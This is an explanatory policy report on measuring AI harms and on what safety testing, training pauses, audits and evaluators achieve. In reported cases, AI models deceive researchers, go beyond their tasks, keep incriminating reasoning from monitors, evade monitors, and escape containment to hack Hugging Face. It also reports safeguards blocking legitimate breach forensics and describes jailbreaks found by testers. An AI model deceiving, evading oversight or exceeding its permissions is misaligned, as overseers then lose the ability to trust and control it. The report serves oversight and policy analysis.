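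Anthropic's published results for Claude Opus 4.1 vary widely with the test. The model responded appropriately to 97.2 per cent of single messages with a clear risk of suicide or self-harm, but in only 56 per cent of conversations with several turns. When Anthropic asked it to continue real conversations that had already gone badly, it responded appropriately in 36 per cent. Its share of undesired responses could therefore be 3, 44 or 64 per cent. The newer Opus 4.5 scored 98.6, 86 and 91 per cent on the same three tests, so the improvement in 2025 was not limited to ChatGPT.

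Products from the same company differ too. In a July 2026 comparison of voice models, OpenAI gave its older voice mode a safety score of 0.89 on self-harm and the new one 0.96. The smaller versions scored 0.81 and 0.92, respectively.

*Assessing AI Companion Chatbot Safety for Vulnerable Users* (2026) describes how four general chatbots responded to a simulated teenage girl with suicidal thoughts. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 recognised the risk in their first replies. The researchers marked Gemini 3.1 Pro's reply in the eleventh turn as harmful, and Grok 4.3's in the twentieth. Grok's reply validated the girl's harmful beliefs but also gave her crisis numbers. These are single examples, but they give reason to doubt that one company's failure rate applies to the others.

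### An undesired reply is not an injury

Besides barring encouragement to die, OpenAI's standards require a model to respond with empathy and direct people to professional help, so an answer can fail because it leaves out a helpline. The clinicians who graded answers for OpenAI often disagreed about whether an answer met the standards, reaching the same conclusion 71 to 77 per cent of the time.

Most of the 4 million conversations may therefore have done no lasting damage, while a few may have contributed to a death, and the estimate cannot distinguish between them. It also leaves out the benefit of the other 8 million, some of which may have led a person to seek help. Mengesha and colleagues write that a full analysis would have to subtract the harm that chatbots prevent.

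### Newer company figures and outside checks

OpenAI does not appear to have updated the 0.15 per cent figure since October 2025. Its February 2026 update on mental health contained no new estimate of how many users were in distress. In May it reported that further safety measures had improved safe responses by 50 per cent in difficult, long conversations about suicide and self-harm. Readers cannot calculate a failure rate from this without a starting point, because the share of safe responses could have risen from 60 to 90 per cent or from 20 to 30 per cent.

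OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports significant gains in September on conversations where the risk becomes clear only from context. According to the card, scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable because the tests and graders have changed. The improvement probably continued into 2026, but the newer scores cannot be added to the earlier series.

OpenAI has better numbers than these. In its November 2025 addendum, the company said it measures undesired answers about self-harm in live use. Statistical confidence is low at first because such answers are rare and the early trials are small. OpenAI reported only the direction of change. GPT-5.1 Instant was about as safe on self-harm as the version before it, and the reasoning model had improved.

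Outside testers have not found a steady improvement. Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Simulations*, gave several models harmful requests about suicide and self-harm. GPT-5 gave potentially harmful answers 12 per cent of the time, GPT-5.1 44 per cent and GPT-5.2 29 per cent. On two other published tests about suicide and self-harm, all three models scored close to 100 per cent. The models were tested without ChatGPT's extra safeguards, so the results don't show what ChatGPT's users received, but they are evidence against assuming that every new model is safer than the last.

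Larger outside tests also cannot measure the rate of harm among the public, because they simulate users. *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior* (2026) used a Claude model to play troubled users in 810 conversations with nine chatbots. *What do AI chatbots do after users decline therapeutic redirection* (2026) tested 17 chatbots from eight companies with scripted conversations in September 2026. Such audits do allow fair comparisons between chatbots, because every chatbot faces the same users.

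### What a better measurement looks like

Stamatis and colleagues also examined 20,000 real conversations with Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Most of the researchers work for its maker, Slingshot AI, which explains their access but is also a reason to treat the findings with caution. An AI model flagged 800 conversations as possibly involving suicide or self-harm. Ash's safety software had already caught 456 of them. Clinicians reviewed the rest and confirmed 80 cases. In three of these, all involving self-harm without suicidal intent, the user had received no crisis resources.

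Three failures in 20,000 conversations is 0.015 per cent, and three in 800 flagged conversations is 0.38 per cent. Mengesha and colleagues asked a different kind of question, which concerns only people who bring up suicide or self-harm. Clinicians found six such people in a random sample of 600 conversations, or 1 per cent. That suggests about 200 in the full set, so three failures would be roughly 1.5 per cent. A company could honestly publish any of these rates, so readers would need to know which denominator it used.

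All six people in the random sample received crisis resources. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because six successes cannot rule out a failure rate as high as 39 per cent. Ash's users may also differ from ChatGPT's, and a chatbot can give a helpline number and still say something harmful.

The method would still work for a general chatbot. If 0.15 per cent of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, a random sample would need about 200,000 users to include 300 of them. Reading that many users' conversations is impractical and intrusive. Instead, the company's software could select the relevant conversations, outside clinicians could grade them with names removed, and a smaller random sample would show what the software had missed.

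### Why cyberattacks and scams are harder to measure

Mengesha and colleagues also asked how many large financial firms suffered data breaches through AI-enabled attacks. Verizon, which compiles breach reports from many countries, recorded 117 breaches at large financial firms in the year to October 2024 and 50 the year after. Over the same period, breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of most firms in those totals was unknown, and the mix of organisations that report to Verizon changes each year, so even the direction of the trend is uncertain.

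No source records which breaches involved AI. Mengesha and colleagues assumed that nearly all sophisticated attacks now involve it, which turns a question about AI into one about cybercrime in general. Exposure is no easier to establish, because firms rarely disclose failed attacks and don't notice some of them. Mengesha and colleagues judged the question unclassifiable.

There is more data on deepfake investment scams, but it also doesn't show whether the harm is growing faster than use. Complaints of investment fraud to the FBI rose from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025, and reported losses rose from $6.57 billion to $8.65 billion. About 4,400 of the 2025 complaints, with losses of $632 million, mentioned AI, but the FBI had not reported AI use separately before, so these figures can't be compared with earlier years. Many victims also don't know whether a video was fake, and older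 surveys suggest that only about 5 per cent complain to a government body or consumer organisation.

Nobody knows how many deepfake scams people saw. Mengesha and colleagues think it more likely than not that attempts grew faster than successful scams, which would make the trend "mitigating", but that label would be misleading. If criminals use AI to send ten times as many messages and find twice as many victims, the harm per message falls by 80 per cent even though the public is worse off. For deliberate harm, victims per million residents are a better measure of the danger than victims per attempt.

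Good records make the trend for driverless cars easier to judge. US companies must report certain crashes. Reported crashes rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, while the estimated distance driven rose from 57 million to 187 million miles, so the crash rate fell from about 9.4 to 5.4 per million miles. This improvement is almost the same size as the one for suicide conversations, but the classifier's weight on "mitigating" is 91 per cent for crashes and 58.6 per cent for suicide conversations, mainly because the number of crashes is much more certain.

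### Who holds the missing data?

| Missing figure | What it would help to settle | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly conversations about suicide and self-harm, by product and age group | Exposure | Chatbot companies |
| Software flags, with the share that people reviewed and found correct | How far to trust the exposure figure | Chatbot companies |
| Share of relevant conversations with a harmful reply, from random samples | Harm rate | Chatbot companies |
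| Deaths, suicide attempts and hospital admissions | Whether harmful replies lead to injury | Coroners, hospitals and health insurers |
| Attempted and successful cyberattacks, with signs of AI use | Both trends for cybercrime | Targeted firms, security companies and regulators |
| Scam attempts and payments to scammers | Both trends for fraud | Online platforms, phone companies and banks |

The companies that run chatbots hold most of the missing data on chatbot harms. OpenAI says outsiders cannot see real conversations because of users' privacy, but privacy does not prevent it from publishing totals or shares like those it released in October 2025.

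Company data have gaps too. Williams and colleagues left out ChatGPT's temporary chats and people who had not let OpenAI use their conversations to improve its models. Someone discussing suicide may be especially likely to choose those settings, so a rate based on the remaining conversations could exclude some of the people at greatest risk.

Outcomes are the hardest part to measure, because a company that sees a user receive a dangerous answer usually does not learn whether the person was hurt, and a coroner may not know that a chatbot was involved in a death. To connect the two, researchers would need coroners to ask about chatbot use and companies to match deaths to user accounts, with the family's permission or a court order.

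## What does more checking achieve, and what does it cost?

The benefits of checking are even harder to count than the failures, because a prevented harm leaves no lawsuit, database entry or coroner's report. The best evidence comes from cases in which a test or review changed what a company did. There were several in 2026, but most public information about them comes from the companies themselves.

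### What outside testers found

UK AISI's experts found a *universal jailbreak* for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, a single method that gets past a model's safeguards on many different requests. It got the model to give prohibited hacking help on every malicious query OpenAI had supplied, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. OpenAI later updated its safeguards.

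The next models had flaws too. Transformer noted in July that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each list several vulnerabilities found by UK AISI. Neither card lists any from CAISI, though CAISI may have reported some privately. OpenAI says it reproduces each jailbreak testers report, fixes it and tests again. It also used more than 700,000 hours of processor time to search automatically for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6. At an assumed price of $1 to $2 an hour, that search would have cost roughly $1 million, or about a tenth of CAISI's annual appropriation.

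Fixing a flaw can take little time. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that, under certain conditions, let an attacker control a user's session and impersonate the user. The attack worked about half the time, and OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day, according to the law firm Burges Salmon. UK AISI found more than a dozen other flaws in the safeguards of GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent. It was helped by access to versions that refuse nothing and to the written reasoning of OpenAI's safety monitor.

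A government body found these flaws, so outsiders have good reason to believe they existed. But outsiders usually have to rely on the developer's claim that the flaws were repaired, unless the testers attack the final version again. The repairs also don't make a system secure, since UK AISI has found vulnerabilities in every system it has tested. Still, when it tested two models released six months apart, one took 40 times as much expert effort to break as the other for some kinds of malicious request. That is good evidence that safeguards can improve, because it comes from the people trying to defeat them.

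### A cancelled release

OpenAI planned to launch GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but on September 28 it confirmed that it would not, because the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). In internal tests the model had failed to follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026). Its main selling point was to be that it worked better without human help, which is when such faults do the most damage.

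This is the clearest case against the claim that safety tests never stop a release. But OpenAI made the decision itself, and it does not appear to have published a system card for the cancelled model. Outsiders therefore can't tell how far the model fell short, or compare it properly with its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, which was released in November (Mowshowitz, *AI #195*, 2026).

Limited use of a model inside a company can also reveal failures that the company's tests miss. In July, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described a model trained to work on long tasks. A small group of staff using it saw new kinds of failure that the company's tests had not caught. OpenAI paused their access and built new tests from the failures.

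### Pauses in training

In August OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for successful work) on its latest models intended for release. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the pause to the Hugging Face breach and to early evidence that the model Astra could reach the company's "Critical" level for hacking. *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI had committed in its safety framework to pausing development at that level.

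During the pause, staff isolated the training systems more strictly and extended the monitoring of agents' actions and reasoning. OpenAI reported in September that it had held back its largest planned run for longer and restarted it on August 28, after setting new requirements.

GPT-6 Astra came out on September 3. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that in a simulation of more than 54,000 of the company's internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as GPT-5.6 Sol. The pause had improved monitoring, but Astra was also harder to monitor. According to the same document, it was better at keeping incriminating information out of its written reasoning, and it sometimes evaded the monitors when researchers told it to.

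A second pause ran from September 20 to October 1, after a research model gained limited internet access. August's controls had evidently not been enough, but this time OpenAI stopped the work, which it had not done after a similar alert in June. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says that frontier training now runs without live internet access and that a central system can stop a job's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt.

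METR and Redwood Research later confirmed much of what happened in the Hugging Face breach. There appears to be no comparable outside report on whether either pause worked.

### Anthropic's delay

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced on November 30 that the company had delayed the pretraining (the first phase of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Anthropic wanted time to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment. No incident had prompted the delay, according to the passage that StanislavKrym (2026) quotes in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*.

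Anthropic has also paused some launches and, as an experiment, will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on stronger ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Nobody outside Anthropic has publicly verified the delay. One reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had finished one round of pretraining and would have spent those weeks on later phases anyway. Another replied that an employee would probably expose a fake delay. The METR staff who work inside Anthropic could be well placed to check, if the company let them see its training schedule and publish what they found.

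The announcement was a change of course. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that in February Anthropic had withdrawn a commitment to pause training if a model's abilities outgrew the company's control over it, arguing against one developer pausing alone. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic pointed to a 186-page risk report and said its own safeguards made a pause unnecessary, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. Voluntary policies can evidently change several times in a year. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded the non-profit Guidelight AI Standards, told Fortune (2026) that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing", not ad hoc decisions.

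### How much time does a delay buy?

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled Anthropic's six-week delay to pretraining and found that it would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. The effect is small because Anthropic's other research continues during the delay. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect.

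A waiting period before a company can use a new model for AI research does more, because it slows each round of improvement. Amodei has proposed a legal minimum of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They used the AI Futures Project's model, so their results are not independent of Lifland's.

| Measure | Lifland's estimate | Gould and Bostock's estimate for superintelligence |
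|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining | 2 to 3 days for dangerous capabilities | None given |
| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks for full automation of AI research; about 4 weeks for nearly all white-collar work | 37 days |
| Longer wait for each new model | 60 to 90 days: about 2 months for AI research; 3.5 to 5 months for nearly all white-collar work | 60 days: 126 days |

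These figures are all medians or single results from a model of events that have never happened, and Lifland stresses the uncertainty. They also measure only when capabilities arrive. If Anthropic spends six weeks making its weights much harder to steal, that benefit will outlast the delay but won't appear in the forecast.

Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" for a company because the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. A pause can therefore take away a large part of one company's lead and still give everyone else very little extra time. Lifland concludes that governments should negotiate a slowdown with China. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei supports coordination but calls a general pause "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

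### When delay and caution do harm

Delaying a release also delays its benefits, which sometimes include improved safety. Mengesha and colleagues estimate that undesired chatbot replies about suicide and self-harm fell by about 400,000 between July and August 2025, when GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o. On the same uncertain assumptions, delaying GPT-5 by another month for more tests would have left most users with GPT-4o and caused several hundred thousand more of those replies. A fair assessment of any delay has to compare the new model with the one people would use in the meantime.

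Safeguards can also block legitimate work. While investigating the attack on its servers, Hugging Face asked commercial American models to analyse the attacker's commands. The models' safeguards blocked the requests because they could not tell someone investigating a break-in from someone committing one, according to TechCentral.ie's *OpenAI models escaped containment, hacked major AI application library* (2026). The investigators switched to GLM 5.2, a Chinese model they could run on their own computers. The attacking models had been running without the filters OpenAI uses in its products.

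Better filters can only partly solve this, because defending software and attacking it require much of the same knowledge. One successful jailbreak of Anthropic's Fable amounted to asking it to "fix this code", Mowshowitz wrote in *GPT-5.6*. An attacker can exploit a flaw that the model found in order to repair it. When Anthropic released Fable 5 in June, it acknowledged that its cautious safeguards would catch some harmless requests. OpenAI similarly acknowledged that its limits on Astra would prevent agencies and businesses from doing some work on their own defences, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

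A developer can reduce the damage by giving known defenders wider access. But the developer is then responsible for choosing them, and an organisation under attack can't wait weeks for approval. Training also helps, since making a model safer doesn't always make it refuse more. OpenAI reports that Astra handles unsafe requests better than GPT-5.6 Sol and refuses fewer harmless ones.

Monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new system adds about 20 per cent to the computing needed to run the models it monitors. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* argues that such costs make it harder for new companies to build advanced models. This objection is weaker for monitoring than for audits, because the cost of monitoring depends on how much a company runs its models, while an audit has a large fixed cost. For example, a $5 million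 audit would take 0.05 per cent of revenue at a company with $10 billion in revenue and 5 per cent at one with $100 million. Exempting smaller developers avoids most of that problem but leaves their models unaudited.

### How independent are the evaluators?

Contract excerpts that OpenAI published in November 2025 classify the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, along with any work an outside evaluator produces by using them. Under such terms, an evaluator that had tested GPT-6.1 Astra could not have published its results without OpenAI's approval, because the model was never released. The terms of the contract are also confidential. OpenAI says it reviews publications to protect secrets and correct errors, and several critical reports have passed that review.

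Evaluators also depend on employees who know what to show them. In October 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. It said the firings "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that an investigation had found the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information", according to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), an Associated Press story.

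The researchers dispute this. Korbak wrote that OpenAI said it fired him for how he had communicated with METR, which the company had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face breach. He also wrote that talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on keeping AI systems possible to monitor, and the three researchers' letter says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired the researchers for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests.

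Both accounts could be partly true. Speaking to METR may have been part of Korbak's job, and he could still have broken a rule about what to share. A company that holds dangerous technical secrets needs such rules. But OpenAI does not appear to have said publicly what the researchers disclosed or which policy they broke, so outsiders can't judge whether dismissal was proportionate.

The researchers fear that the episode has discouraged colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety. That could happen even if OpenAI was right, because employees who aren't sure what they're allowed to say may avoid evaluators altogether. OpenAI's formal work with METR has continued, and the two signed a new agreement in November. Such agreements would help more if they listed what employees may tell an evaluator without asking first.

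### Who should do the checking?

The main proposals suit different failures.

| Checker | Failure it is best placed to catch | A known case it might have changed | What it would probably miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety teams | Faults in a new feature or update; flagged conversations | Grok's image editor | Problems that managers choose to accept |
| Embedded evaluators | Unfinished tests, overruled objections and early warnings | The signs before the Hugging Face breach | Faults that nobody thinks to look for |
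| Licensed auditors | A company breaking its own safety rules | X's missing assessment of Grok's risks | Changes between audits |
| Government testers with power to block | Dangerous abilities, and releases despite known flaws | A model like GPT-6.1 Astra, if its developer had wanted to release it | Harm that builds up over months of ordinary conversation |
| Courts | Warnings that a company ignored | OpenAI's handling of the Tumbler Ridge account | Harm that nobody can trace or afford to litigate |

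Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have made voluntary commitments to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The promise of a safety team probably matters most at SpaceX, since xAI's safety team was reportedly much smaller than its rivals' in 2025. Minimum standards for internal controls are not due until January 31, 2027, so each company may have a large say in what its auditors check if they start work before then.

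Illinois has gone further by requiring annual independent audits of large frontier developers from 2028, the first state law of its kind, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). An auditor could compare a company's safety rules with its records and find, for example, that staff had skipped tests they had promised. But OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra and two other models in September 2026 alone, so a yearly audit can't examine each release before the public uses it. The audit could also become a formality if the company picks a lenient auditor or is free to ignore the findings. Licensing auditors would address the problem of lenient ones, because a government could withdraw the licence of an auditor that overlooked obvious faults, but it would not make a company act on the findings.

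Amodei's proposals target those gaps more directly. He would require a risk assessment each time a company starts training a new frontier model or using one internally, which would cover models the public never sees. Embedded evaluators would have a legal right to roughly the same access as employees, so they would depend less on the company's goodwill. The government could use a defined procedure to block a model's release or its training. In June, his *Policy on the AI Exponential* had already called for mandatory outside testing and a power to block releases.

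Lifland supports these measures but expects officials and companies to disagree about what counts as too dangerous, because the science of risk assessment is immature. He would still rather give the government the final decision than trust companies to weigh the public's interests against their own. The political contest over Mythos and Fable is a reason to insist on a defined procedure. Government testing does not guarantee safety, since UK AISI's tests led to attacks on real targets.

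What more checking achieves depends largely on what the law requires testers to measure. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that OpenAI wants national requirements based on a model's capabilities. Such rules would suit risks such as hacking and biological weapons, but they would probably have missed GPT-4o's flattery, which was not a dangerous capability.

Courts can force a company to hand over records that it would never show an auditor, but usually only after someone has been hurt. Amodei wants companies to remain liable even when they comply with safety laws, because neither regulation nor lawsuits would be enough alone. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees that liability is vital but insufficient. The threat of damages gives a company a reason to act on a warning, but it is weaker when victims can't prove what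 caused the harm, or when the possible damage is more than any company could pay.
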